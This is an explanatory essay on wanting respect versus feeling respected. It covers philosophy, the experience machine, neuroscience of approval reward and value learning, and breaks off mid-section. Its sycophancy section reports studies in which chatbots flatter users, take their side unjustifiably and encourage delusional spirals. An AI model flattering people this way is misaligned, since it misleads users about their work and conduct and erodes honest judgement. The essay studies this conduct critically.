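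Rank is by definition a person's position relative to others. If five colleagues hold ranks 1 to 5, their ranks add up to 15. If the person in fifth place moves up to second, she gains three places and the people who were second, third and fourth each lose one, so the total is still 15. The total is also 15 if all five tie, since each then has the middle rank of 3.

Unlike rank, respect can increase for everyone at once. If each of the five receives an average rating of 4 out of 7, their averages total 20. If they all become better at their jobs and more helpful, each might receive a 5, which raises the total to 25 even though nobody has moved up in rank.

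People can therefore put a great deal of effort into competing for rank and end up where they started. Anderson and colleagues retell a story about a company whose vice presidents had identical offices, each with a one-pen desk set. One of them moved up to a two-pen set, and within four days they had all worked their way up to three pens. If the five colleagues each work three extra evenings to get ahead and their ranks stay the same, they have worked 15 extra evenings between them without anyone gaining rank. The work may still be useful, and they may respect each other more for it.

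A group can also have more than one ranking. Anderson and Hildreth describe an imaginary scientific team whose members defer to the best theorist when they choose hypotheses, to the best statistician when they analyse data and to the best writer when they describe their results. Each of these people can rank first at something, even though within each ranking one person can move up only if someone else moves down.

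The ranks people believe they hold have no fixed total. If five colleagues all think they are in first place, their felt ranks add up to 5, even though at least four of them are wrong.

### How much people differ

Some people want power and others avoid it, and psychologists usually treat the desire for power as a personality trait. Anderson and colleagues think the desire for status is more widespread, but they don't know why. They suggest that people may approve more of wanting respect than of wanting to control others, or that respect may last longer than power because powerful people provoke others to unite against them.

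However, not everyone asks for high status. In research by Anderson, Willer and co-authors, 88 per cent of participants wanted one of the top two ranks in a laboratory group, but only 55 per cent wanted to be at or near the top of a group they already belonged to. Later studies in the same paper found that people chose a lower rank when they thought the group expected them to. Some of those who didn't ask for a high rank in their own group may therefore have wanted more status than they felt entitled to request, but others may have been content with less.

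Wanting status also differs from feeling that one has it. In the 2018 survey of 680 adults, Mahadevan and colleagues measured both and compared them with self-esteem and anxiety.

| Correlation with | Feeling that one has status | Wanting status |
|---|---|---|
| Self-esteem | 0.61 | −0.09 |
| Anxiety | −0.33 | 0.24 |

People who felt respected tended to have higher self-esteem and less anxiety, while those who wanted status more had slightly lower self-esteem and more anxiety. Both patterns remained when the researchers accounted for felt status, felt inclusion and the desire for each. The survey cannot show whether wanting status makes people anxious or whether anxious people seek status for reassurance.

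Mahadevan and colleagues also found that feeling respected went with higher self-esteem and less anxiety to about the same degree in people who were keen on status and people who were not. They had expected felt status to matter more to people who wanted it more. One possible reason for the result is that the questionnaire about wanting status partly measured wanting success. It included the statement "Above all, I want to be successful", and a person can want to succeed at something without much caring who admires her for it.

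## Whether people want others' respect or the feeling of it

People will work for status even when it earns them no money, but they could be working either to be respected or to feel respected. One argument concludes that they only ever want the feeling:

1. Gaining status feels good, and the good feeling reinforces whatever a person did to gain it, which means that they become more likely to do it again.
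2. Whatever reinforces a pursuit is its goal.
3. So the goal of seeking status is the good feeling.

### The argument from reinforcement

The first premise is plausible, because even false feedback about status can raise self-esteem. If an audience laughs at a comedian's joke, she will probably tell it again, even if half of them were only being polite.

The second premise confuses the cause of a desire with its object, which is whatever would satisfy it. A man may have taken up birdwatching because his first sightings thrilled him. The thrill explains why he now gets up at dawn, but what he wants is to see a bittern. If his friends fooled him with a stuffed one, he would be just as thrilled, but he would not have what he wanted.

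The premise also has an implausible implication. If people want status partly because natural selection favoured ancestors who sought it, then by the same reasoning their real goal in seeking status would be to have more surviving children, even for a monk who wants his abbot's respect.

Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop and philosopher, made a further objection to the view that all desires aim at pleasure, which is that many pleasures depend on already wanting something else. A birdwatcher enjoys seeing a bittern, but his wife, who has no interest in birds, feels nothing when she sees it. Similarly, praise means little to us from someone whose opinion we don't care about. Butler's point doesn't cover every case, since a warm bath is pleasant whether or not we wanted one. Some of the pleasure of praise may be like that, especially for small children, who enjoy a smile before they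 know what respect is.

The argument from reinforcement therefore fails, but this does not show that people want real respect. Respect and the feeling of it usually occur together, so to tell which one people want, we need cases in which someone has one without the other.

### A scholar, a composer and a ruler

Suppose a historian's colleagues praise her books to her face but mock them when she leaves the room. She never finds out and retires happy. Another historian hears the same praise from colleagues who mean it. The two feel equally respected throughout their careers, so if people want only the feeling of respect, both got what they wanted.

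If the first historian did learn the truth, she would think that she had never had her colleagues' respect, rather than that she had just lost it. She would also think that she had been wrong about her whole career. Someone who wanted only the feeling would have no reason to see those years as a failure, since she had the feeling at the time. The discovery would also hurt, and she might worry that the same colleagues had blocked her promotion, but neither explains why she would change her mind about the past.

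Thomas Nagel used a similar case in his 1970 essay *Death* to argue that something can be bad for a person who never experiences it. Some philosophers reject this claim about well-being. The claim that the historian wanted something she did not get is easier to defend, because people can want things they will never know about.

The desire for fame after death is the clearest example of wanting respect itself and not just the feeling of it. A composer who knows he is dying may spend his last weeks correcting a score so that later generations will admire it. He won't be alive to enjoy their admiration. He may enjoy imagining it now, but only because he wants it, and if he wanted only to imagine it, he could leave the score as it was. But he may instead want the music to be good, or want people to hear it, and not care whether they admire him. If he would be just as happy for the publisher to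 print it under someone else's name, he is not an example of wanting respect.

A ruler who knows that his subjects obey but hate him has neither their respect nor the feeling of it, and he may not mind. According to Suetonius, the emperor Caligula liked to quote a line from a play, "Let them hate me, so long as they fear me." Someone like this wants dominance, so the question of whether he wants respect or the feeling of it does not apply to him.

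Another ruler may want admiration and pay crowds to cheer. If he also punishes anyone who stays silent, those who love him and those who hate him will cheer equally loudly, so he can't learn from the cheering what they think of him. He has a reason to send someone to listen in the taverns if he wants his subjects' respect, and a reason not to if he wants only to feel respected. The manager of the building-supplies office could similarly find out what his staff think of him by asking someone who would tell him the truth. But avoiding bad news is only weak evidence that a person doesn't care about the facts, since people who very much want to be healthy also put off medical tests.

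### The experience machine

Our judgements about invented historians and rulers may not match what we would choose for ourselves. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked readers to imagine a machine that could give them any experiences they wanted while they floated in a tank. Someone in the machine could feel that she was writing a great novel and that the whole world admired her for it, and she would believe it was all real. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in and concluded that something besides experience matters to them.

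Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, separate two claims in this argument and contend that experiments count against both. The first is that the great majority of reasonable people prefer reality to the machine. The second is that the best explanation for this preference is that they value reality for its own sake.

Status quo bias, a tendency to prefer things as they are, is a rival explanation for the refusals. Nozick's readers believe they are living in reality, so plugging in would mean leaving the life they know. In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, Felipe de Brigard (2010) reversed the choice. He told students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along, and asked whether they wanted to unplug. He gave three groups of 24 students different descriptions of their real lives.

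| Real life outside the machine | Students who chose to unplug |
|---|---|
| Prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| No description | 54% |
| Multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

If contact with reality mattered greatly to people, we would expect far more than half to unplug when reality was not a prison. De Brigard concludes that refusing Nozick's machine is not evidence that people value contact with reality. But the results don't suggest people want only pleasant experiences either, since half the students turned down a life of luxury in Monaco. With 24 students in each group, the figures of 50 and 54 per cent could each be wrong by about 20 points.

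Dan Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to remove several biases one at a time. In his version of Nozick's original scenario, 84 per cent of participants chose reality. The figure fell by 16 percentage points when he reduced distractions such as doubts about whether the machine would work. It fell by another 12 points when participants chose for a stranger, and by 12 more when the stranger had already spent half his life in the machine. In this last version, slightly more than half preferred the machine.

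This large change shows that most of the refusals in the original scenario do not reflect a firm attachment to reality. But over 40 per cent of participants in the final version still thought the stranger should choose reality, even though the machine offered the more enjoyable life. Some of them may have misunderstood the scenario or distrusted the machine. The simplest reading is that people differ, and that many care about both how their lives feel and what is actually happening in them.

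The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* discusses an "expertise objection" to this research, which holds that trained philosophers judge such cases more reliably than survey participants do. This may be a good objection when the question is what makes a life go well, but it is a weak one when the question is what people want, because ordinary people's answers are then the evidence we need.

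Entering the experience machine would also mean giving up many things at once. Someone could refuse it because she wants to look after her real children, yet be satisfied with only feeling respected at work. A narrower test would offer two new options, so that neither was the status quo. In the first, the researcher would tell ten people about something admirable the participant had done, and the participant would never learn how they reacted. In the second, the researcher would tell the participant that ten people admired her, but tell those people nothing. Someone who wants respect should choose the first option, and someone who wants only the feeling should choose the second. The second option would work only if the participant could forget choosing it, so in practice participants would have to choose for someone else.

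### Flattery that people can see through

If people enjoy praise they know is insincere, feeling respected may not depend on believing that anyone respects them. In a 2010 study, Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta showed participants an advertisement in which a shop complimented its readers on their sense of style. The participants could see that the shop wanted their money, and on reflection they discounted the compliment. But their initial favourable reaction persisted alongside the more sceptical opinion and had more influence on their later behaviour.

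B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass found in 1997 that people also respond to flattery from computers. They had 41 people work on a task with a computer that gave them either praise or neutral comments. Some of those praised thought the praise depended on how well they were doing, while the others knew it didn't. Compared with people who received neutral comments, both praised groups felt better, liked the computer more and thought they had performed better.

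These studies are some of the best evidence that the feeling is important. Nobody in the 1997 experiment could reasonably think they had earned the computer's respect. But the participants did not ask for the flattery or give anything up for it, so the experiment shows only that people enjoy empty praise when they get it. They may still want real respect. Participants who knew the praise was meaningless also thought they had performed better, so it may have affected what they believed as well as how they felt.

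### Chatbots that flatter

Chatbots often agree with users or praise them more than is justified, which AI researchers call sycophancy. Researchers can therefore test how people respond to a lot of approval that doesn't come from another person.

Steve Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people in total for *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. In the first, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Some discussed gun control with a version told to affirm their views, a version told to question them, or the model without special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used the newer GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and healthcare. The third, with 1,183 people, tested whether the effects came from the validation or from the facts the chatbots presented.

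People preferred flattering chatbots to disagreeable ones and, after talking to a flattering one, were more inclined to rate themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that flattery made people's political attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and their certainty 4.04 points higher. One-sided facts accounted for the more extreme attitudes, and validation for how much people enjoyed the conversation. The paper was a preprint and had not been peer-reviewed when Hedrih (2026) described it in January in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*.

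The effect on self-ratings may not be robust. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), also a preprint, reports five studies with 3,075 people. In one, 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with an assigned chatbot every other day for three weeks or had no chatbot. When comparing themselves with the average person, those who talked to a flattering chatbot did not reliably rate themselves higher than those who talked to a neutral one. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations, so any real effect was probably small. Participants in this study talked about their own lives, while those in the earlier experiments talked about politics, which could explain the different results.

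In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Myra Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied people seeking advice about conflicts. They first found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than human advisers did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict in which most people would think they were in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or told them they were at fault. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or did not.

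In this live conversation, people whose chatbot took their side rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right on a seven-point scale and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. They trusted the chatbot's competence 0.43 points more and its integrity 0.45 points more, and were 0.61 points more willing to use it again.

In one of the imagined-conflict experiments, the researchers told half of the 801 participants that a person had written the reply and half that an AI had, though AI had written all the replies. People trusted the supposed human more, rating that adviser's integrity 1.09 points higher, and were more willing to go back to them. But the flattery affected people's opinion of their own behaviour about equally, whichever source they believed it came from.

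How much people seem to like flattery depends partly on what researchers compare it with. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, assigned people to one of four versions of the same AI model, which they used either to discuss policy questions or to get feedback on emails they had written. People rated the version that put accuracy ahead of agreement as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. But they rated the two versions told to be more flattering no higher than the default, which already agreed with users' stated views about 72 per cent of the time on one test.

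| Study | People | Flattering chatbot compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathje and colleagues | 3,285 | A chatbot that challenged users | People preferred the flattering chatbot |
| Myra Cheng and colleagues, live conversation | 800 | A chatbot that did not take the user's side | Willingness to return was 0.61 points higher |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, choice study | 500 | A neutral chatbot and a challenging one | 54.6% chose the flattering chatbot |
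| Naveed and Fain | 398 | The model's default behaviour | No reliable difference in ratings |

The first two comparisons cannot distinguish a liking for approval from a dislike of criticism. Myra Cheng and her colleagues tried to write neutral replies as a baseline, but readers often took them as approval. The choice study is more informative because it also offered a neutral chatbot, and a majority still chose the flattering one over both alternatives.

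### Whether users know that the praise is empty

These conversations did not make anyone think better of the user, but they could still change how users saw themselves, much as the false-feedback experiments did. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined conversations in which chatbots had encouraged users' delusions. In 37.5 per cent of their messages, the chatbots described the user or the user's ideas as greatly significant, and in 3.6 per cent they claimed that others admired the user. Believing such a claim raises a user's felt status without changing their actual rank.

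People who return to a flattering chatbot may believe its praise, so their return does not show that they prefer a pleasant illusion to the truth. Suppose a writer considers her draft equally likely to be good or poor. Praise from a reader who praises 80 per cent of good drafts and 20 per cent of poor ones should make her 80 per cent confident that it is good. If three such readers praise it independently, the odds rise to 64 to 1, or about 98 per cent. Praise from a chatbot that praises every draft gives her no information, so she should remain at 50 per cent. If she mistakes the chatbot for an honest reader, she will be far too confident, even if all she wants is the truth.

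*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) makes this argument mathematically and tests it by asking people to discover a rule about numbers. Suppose the rule is "any rising numbers" and someone guesses "even numbers rising by two". A chatbot that gives the example 8, 10, 12 supports her guess but brings her no closer to the rule. In the experiment, ordinary chatbots had the same effect as chatbots told to confirm the user's guess. People became more confident and found the rule less often, though they had no obvious reason to prefer a wrong answer.

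Users seem to trust flattering chatbots as judges. In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, participants thought flattering chatbots were unbiased and disagreeable ones highly biased. Myra Cheng and colleagues found that participants often described chatbots that took their side as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and that flattery had more effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), citing earlier research, notes that users generally don't suspect an AI of praising them for strategic reasons.

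People can also hear more from a flattering chatbot than what they want to hear. Human Progress quotes the summary of an experiment in which 1,500 people made decisions with AI advice. The AI flattered them and tended to give reasons that supported their initial leanings, but on average its advice moved their choices away from those leanings. Most of the experts the researchers surveyed had not expected this.

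Trust in the chatbot's judgement only partly explains why people choose flattery. In the choice study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who chose the flattering chatbot were more likely to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. Many users of the flattering chatbot apparently wanted something other than accuracy, although wanting to feel understood is not quite the same as wanting to feel respected.

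The same researchers asked 228 people what kinds of support they would want when discussing a personal problem. Participants valued recognition of their strengths more from someone close than from an AI, by 0.64 standard deviations, but the source made no reliable difference for practical advice. This suggests that people care who respects them, though they may simply have expected an AI's praise to feel less good. Another group, who actually talked to a flattering chatbot, rated it much higher than a neutral one for recognizing their strengths.

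None of the chatbot experiments offered users a person's respect as an alternative, so they cannot show that people would choose feeling respected over being respected. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that many people in online discussions were irritated by praise they recognised as automatic, while others described becoming dependent on the praise. People who post complaints are probably not typical users, but their irritation suggests that they want more than compliments.

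## How the brain's rewards could produce status-seeking

People enjoy praise, even from a computer, and many also want other people's respect. Someone may work late every evening to become a respected barrister or the best-known player of an online game. Neither kind of rank existed when human brains evolved, so genes cannot have built in a desire for either. Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, has proposed how genes could produce such desires indirectly.

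### Drives and desires

Byrnes starts from reinforcement learning, in which a learner tries actions and receives a signal called reward. The signal is positive when things go well and negative when they go badly, and the learner does more of whatever came before positive reward. In Byrnes (2025), *Social drives 1*, reward means a signal inside the brain. When a hungry mouse eats cheese, the reward is the resulting signal in its brain, not the cheese.

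A simple learning rule shows how this works:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

Suppose a girl has no expectations about telling jokes, so their value to her is 0, and her learning rate is 0.2. Her parents laugh at a joke, which gives her a reward of 10, and the value rises to 2. After two more laughs it reaches 4.88. If her parents then stop laughing and she gets no reward, it falls to 3.90 after the next joke and 3.12 after the one after that.

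Byrnes calls the girl's wish to tell jokes a desire, meaning something a person has learned to want for its own sake because thinking of it came just before a reward. A desire fades if the rewards stop. An innate drive is a circuit that produces the reward. Byrnes places these circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, two evolutionarily old regions deep in the brain. Genes could build a drive that makes her parents' laughter rewarding, and she could learn from that reward to want to tell jokes.

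### Why genes cannot simply specify high rank

Even a drive that rewards approval is hard to build. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes (2024) argues that each person's brain learns its concepts from scratch and stores them as unlabeled patterns of activity. Nobody could predict before a boy is born which pattern will mean that Xiu thinks he is cute. A very similar pattern might mean that Fang thinks so, and he may feel differently about that. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem.

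Genes can build crude detectors. For example, a brainstem circuit might respond to small, skittering shapes, and so react to most spiders and some harmless insects. But a barrister's reputation and a gamer's fame share no shape or sound that such a detector could respond to.

### From other people's feelings to Approval Reward

Byrnes thinks the brain solves this problem by starting with things that genes can specify. People have inborn detectors for faces, voices and eye contact. In his proposal, these detectors trigger a signal that the person is paying attention to someone else.

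Learning then extends the signal to cases where nobody is present. Some brain cells learn which thoughts usually accompany an inborn reaction, and afterwards those thoughts alone can trigger it. This is why people get nervous when they hear there is a spider behind them. Attention helps the brain learn the right association. If a spider appears while a man is daydreaming about Taylor Swift, his attention jumps to the spider, so he learns to fear spiders, not the singer.

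Other cells learn from a person's own experience which thoughts go with feeling pleased. When a woman sees her colleague Zoe grin, she thinks of happiness, even if she isn't happy herself. Byrnes proposes that attending to another person makes the brain briefly ignore signals from its own body. If the cells that indicate pleasure are active at that moment, the pleasure is probably Zoe's. An inborn circuit could combine the two signals without any information about who Zoe is or why she is grinning.

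The effect on the woman depends on whether she sees Zoe as a friend or an enemy, and on how important the encounter feels. Byrnes presents this in circuit diagrams, but a simplified version is:

reward = friend or enemy (+1 or −1) × importance × the other person's apparent pleasure

Suppose a neighbour's importance is 1 and a boss's is 3, and both are friends. If each appears to feel 2 points of pleasure, the reward is 2 from the neighbour and 6 from the boss. If the boss appears to feel 2 points of displeasure, the reward is −6. An enemy's pleasure also gives a negative reward.

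This explains only why people care how others feel. To explain why they care about being liked, Byrnes points out that the circuit should respond most strongly when someone makes eye contact or comes over to talk. The other person is usually thinking about us then, so their pleasure or displeasure is often about us too. The same circuit can therefore produce four kinds of reward.

| How we see the other person | They are thinking about us | They are not thinking about us |
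|---|---|---|
| As a friend | Approval Reward, which makes us want them to like and admire us | Sympathy Reward, which makes us want them to be happy |
| As an enemy | Provocation Reward, which makes us want to pick fights with them | Schadenfreude Reward, which makes us want them to suffer |

Approval Reward is strongest for people Byrnes calls "friends and idols", those we feel friendly towards and whose reactions seem important. His nine-year-old son craved his parents' laughter and admiration but hardly cared that a four-year-old idolised him. Byrnes now thinks that how much we want someone's approval depends on how much seems to be at stake. He used to think it was proportional to how much we admire them. The newer view would explain why people can badly want the approval of a boss they only mildly like.

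### Imagined approval and pride

People can also feel Approval Reward when they are alone. If you realise that a confusing remark someone made an hour ago was a compliment, you feel good. Byrnes argues that the reward circuit itself must respond to such thoughts, because otherwise they would lose their appeal. In the joke example, the value of a thought that never brought any reward would fall from 4.88 to about 0.5 after ten repetitions.

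The same mechanism would make people uncomfortable about breaking a friend's rules in secret. Even if they are certain the friend will never find out, imagining the friend's reaction still feels bad, just as a large spider in a sealed box can make people anxious.

Byrnes explains pride in a similar way. A teenager whose friends like baggy jeans feels a little pride when he wears them, because he briefly imagines his friends seeing him. The imagined approval is weaker than real approval, but he can have it whenever he likes. Byrnes guesses that some people imagine approval like this 10,000 times a day, usually without noticing. When someone important to Byrnes compliments one of his blog posts, he wants to reread it, and he thinks this is because he imagines that person enjoying each paragraph.

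On this account, even a codebreaker's pride in work she can never reveal may depend partly on an imagined audience. This is hard to test by asking people, since they could be imagining an audience without knowing it. The figure of 10,000 is not a measurement.

Prestige-seeking follows from the same reward. People who like and admire us tend to be pleased to see us, so we learn to want whatever earns admiration from the people who seem important to us. For example, 13-year-olds often copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds. Genes would not need to specify which clothes, skills or jobs bring prestige, because each person would learn this from the people around them.

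### A separate drive to be feared

Prestige and dominance would come from different drives. Byrnes suggests that a second circuit responds when another person seems frightened or submissive, especially when they are looking at us. Some people would find this rewarding and learn to intimidate others. Such a drive would make evolutionary sense because dominant animals benefit from their rank.

Byrnes sees a possible flaw in this design. If a bully threatens you and your friend together, your friend's fear should not be rewarding to you. He suggests that the circuit might switch off when you are afraid yourself.

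Byrnes argues in an earlier post, *Social status part 2/2*, that people probably have no separate innate drive to lead. They have many other reasons to lead, such as getting the food they like when they choose the restaurant. They may also learn to lead because it makes others admire or fear them.

### When the reward and the regard come apart

Approval Reward depends on how other people seem to feel about us. The manager of the building-supplies office would therefore get the reward even though his staff only seem to admire him. Criticism may have little effect if we ignore the critic, don't think of them as a person, or consider them unimportant. It may even feel good if we see the critic as an enemy.

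Because disapproval is unpleasant, people have a reason to avoid it. A man whose friends dislike his hobby may stop mentioning it, or find friends who share it. Powerful people can go further, because they can often choose whom they spend time with, and flatterers are pleasant company. Their subordinates also feel Approval Reward, especially strongly around someone so important, and this may turn even honest people into flatterers. Byrnes considers himself frank, but when he met famous people he admired, he felt an unusual pull to please them.

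In Byrnes's account, a person comes to desire whatever she was thinking about just before a reward. Someone who enjoys a compliment is often thinking about the other person's opinion rather than her own enjoyment, so she could learn to want the good opinion itself, not only the feeling of being approved of.

### How speculative the proposal is

Nobody has found the groups of neurons that Byrnes describes. He says his confidence falls as the argument proceeds, and he calls the particular circuits for social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best". The latest version, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), is a preprint. He suggests that researchers could look for the signal that indicates another person by finding an inborn face detector, tracing its connections and testing each cell group they reach.

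The proposal is also flexible enough to be hard to refute. If one circuit produces both compassion and the desire for admiration, we might expect the most compassionate people to want admiration most, but Byrnes's impression is that the two vary somewhat independently. He attributes this to differences in when the circuit responds. Someone who reacts strongly to eye contact but barely notices people across a room would mostly learn to want admiration. This could be right, but then either a strong or a weak link between compassion and status-seeking would fit the theory. Byrnes also guesses that people who are hard to excite care more about status relative to compassion. That is easier to test, though he says he hasn't checked it.

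### Brain imaging of reputation and rank

Brain imaging supports the more general claim that a good reputation acts on the brain as a reward. In *Processing of social and monetary rewards in the human striatum*, Izuma, Saito and Sadato (2008) scanned 19 people while they received money or learned that others thought well of them. NIPS (2008), the Japanese institute that announced the result, reports that a good reputation activated the striatum, a region involved in reward, and that the active areas overlapped with those for money.

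Caroline Zink and colleagues published a separate study in the same issue of *Neuron*. *For Love or Money* (Saxe and Haushofer, 2008) summarises the two papers as showing that the striatum responds to money, praise and status with a common reward signal. Activity in the striatum seems to reflect how good something is, and not only how exciting it is. Izuma (2009) cites research in which this activity rose with the amount of money people could win and fell with the amount they could lose.

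But overlapping activity does not show that people have a special drive for status. *The role of the striatum in social behavior*, a 2013 review, notes that the striatum also becomes more active when people give to charity or watch someone else succeed. An area that responds to such different things could respond to reputation because people have learned that a good reputation is useful.

The studies are also better evidence about felt status than about actual rank. In *Nucleus accumbens response to gains in reputation for the self*, participants saw words that they thought others had used to describe them, so the scans measured responses to the reputation they believed they had. The researchers compared the response of the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, to gains in the participants' own reputation with its response to gains in other people's. The difference predicted how much participants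 used social media.

Some results fit Byrnes's idea that approval from someone important matters more. In *Distinctive Roles of Medial Prefrontal Cortex Subregions in Strategic Conformity*, 45 people learned whether partners of higher or lower rank shared their preferences. The striatum and part of the prefrontal cortex responded more strongly to agreement from a higher-ranking partner than from a lower-ranking one. But agreement is not quite the same as approval, since someone may be pleased that a superior agrees because it suggests that they were right.

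According to the 2013 review, a good reputation did not increase striatal activity in people diagnosed with autism. The review attributes this to insensitivity to social rewards. Byrnes's explanation is that many autistic people seem less interested in admiration because they find eye contact overwhelming and learn to avoid it. The scans cannot distinguish between these explanations, because less interest in reputation would produce the same result whatever its cause.

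Other experiments concern rank more directly. In *Social comparison affects reward-related brain activity in the human ventral striatum*, pairs of people did the same paid task in adjacent scanners, and each person's striatum responded to both their own pay and their partner's. *Computations Underlying Social Hierarchy Learning* found that activity in the amygdala and hippocampus varied with the rank of the people participants were looking at, even when the task did not require them to think about rank. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex varied reliably with rank only when participants belonged to the hierarchy themselves.

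Participants in that experiment had to learn who outranked whom, but brain-imaging studies can define rank in different ways. In *Social brains and divides* (Ligneul and colleagues, 2017), people played against opponents whom they beat about 33, 50 or 66 per cent of the time, so rank was closer to dominance than to respect. *Neural mechanisms of social dominance*, a 2015 review, warns that patterns of brain activity tend to differ with the task, although several regions, including the striatum and amygdala, appear repeatedly.

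None of these experiments tests the circuits Byrnes proposes, since their main results concern other parts of the brain. *The Neural Circuit Architecture of Social Hierarchy in Rodents and Primates* describes research in which monkeys of different ranks had different amounts of grey matter in the hypothalamus and brainstem, among other places. This links rank to grey matter in these regions, but doesn't show that the regions contain a drive for approval.

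### Whether evolution gave people the goal of status

Byrnes's proposal is relevant to a dispute that Eli Tyre began with *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, a post on an internet forum about AI. Natural selection favours organisms that leave more copies of their genes, through their own offspring or by helping relatives. But people use contraception, and few plan to maximise their genetic legacy. Some AI researchers take this as a warning that an AI trained to do well by one measure may end up pursuing something else.

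Tyre thought status was an encouraging exception. People recognise high status in very different cultures, whether it depends on money, technical skill or military success. They also make decades-long plans to gain it, in careers that did not exist when humans evolved. He concluded that evolution had made people pursue an abstract concept, status, with all their intelligence. He suggested that a concept of status may have been more useful to our ancestors than one of genetic success, or easier for genes to build in.

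Byrnes replied that people can seek status without having a concept of it. Suppose a boy wants to sit at the popular table at lunch and dreams at dinner of becoming a film star. Both would bring him status, but he may never have connected them. His brain could mark each imagined future as desirable separately, much as a person could plan to eat meat one day and vegetables another without a general idea of eating. Tyre answered that people seek prestige in such varied circumstances that they probably do have a concept of it, even if they cannot put it into words.

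Behaviour alone will rarely show whether Tyre's or Byrnes's explanation is right. If the boy moves to a school where everyone admires the chess team, he may want to join before anyone has praised his chess. Tyre would say he recognised the team as high in status, while Byrnes would say he imagined the other pupils being impressed.

Another reply was that people want status because it helps them get other things. One commenter cited Jacob Cannell's view that status is a proxy for influence over the future. Other people's goodwill makes it easier to get whatever one wants, so evolution would only have needed to make people want things and be good at finding ways to get them. Byrnes disagreed, arguing that genes build in a specific drive that is stronger in some people than in others. The experiments in which people gave up possible winnings for applause are some evidence for his view, though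 the participants may have learned to like applause.

Some commenters doubted that people pursue status as accurately as Tyre suggested. Many people put great effort into improving video-game characters, or feel attached to Taylor Swift or the basketball player LeBron James, with little practical benefit. A defender of Tyre's view replied that people can have real status in a game or a fan club. That is true of a player whose friends admire her, but not of one who plays alone and tells nobody. If she enjoys the game because it makes her feel admired, her desire for status has led her to an activity that gives her none, though she may just like the game.

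Tyre worried from the start that he might be using "status" to mean whatever people turned out to pursue. If a man spends the evening with friends, we can say he is improving his standing with them, and if he works late instead, we can say he wants a promotion. Another commenter answered that the idea still rules out a great deal, because most things a person could do would leave their status unchanged or lower it. Researchers could help meet the objection by measuring status independently. For example, they could ask members of a group which activities they respect, then see whether new members take up those activities more than others that are equally enjoyable and useful.

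Tyre later called his post badly written and said it deserved much of the criticism. He accepted that evolution had failed to make people pursue genetic success, and said his argument did not show that AI would be easy to align with human goals. He still thought status was a counterexample to a claim he had heard, that evolution could only instil desires for things close to the senses, such as sweet tastes. A man may find a woman just as attractive after learning that she is infertile, which suggests that he responds to her appearance rather than her fertility. Tyre could not think of sights and sounds that would explain status-seeking in the same way, since people compete for prestige on forums where they never see each other's faces.

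Learning that someone had paid for the applause would spoil it for most performers, whereas a man may be just as attracted to a woman after learning that she is infertile. The performers' enjoyment depends on what they believe the audience thinks, which supports Tyre's claim that more than sights and sounds is involved. This dependence on belief fits Byrnes's theory equally well, because Approval Reward requires believing that the audience is pleased.

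Byrnes agreed that the desire extends far beyond the senses but thinks it begins with them. On his account, people first feel Approval Reward face to face, and learning extends it to similar situations such as online forums. This works because the concept of happiness applies both to ourselves and to others, so the brain can use its own feelings to recognise other people's. Genetic success offers no such starting point, so evolution could not have made people want it in the same way. Byrnes added that it may be unclear what it means to ask whether Approval Reward makes people want status itself or something that merely overlaps with it, because we partly define status by what people seek.

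Another commenter thought Tyre had combined several claims. People do use their understanding of the world to pursue status, and they plan for it over many years, but the same is true of having children. It doesn't follow that all their status-related desires serve a single purpose, or that those desires match a target defined in advance. A third commenter made a similar point, noting that being groomed is a sign of high rank in some other primate species, but learning this had not made him seek out grooming.

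## What an AI that learns human values would have to represent

People seldom tell their software whether they want to be respected or to feel respected, and many have never asked themselves. An AI system that helps them pursue status would have to infer which they want. Value learning means inferring what people want from their choices, statements or ratings, so that an AI system can act on it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, and that it should be uncertain what they are. He reasons that people can't necessarily put their values into words, so a machine has to be able to respond to values that nobody has stated.

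### Learning from choices and from ratings

Inverse reinforcement learning runs reinforcement learning backwards: a system watches how someone behaves and looks for rewards that would explain it. Since people make mistakes, researchers usually assume that they choose better options more often, but not always. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common version of this assumption, Boltzmann rationality. For a choice between two options, it gives:

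probability of choosing A = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × (value of A − value of B)))

The number β measures how consistently a person chooses the better option. If β is 0, the person chooses at random. If A is one point better than B, a person with a β of 1 chooses A 73 per cent of the time, and a person with a β of 3 does so 95 per cent of the time.

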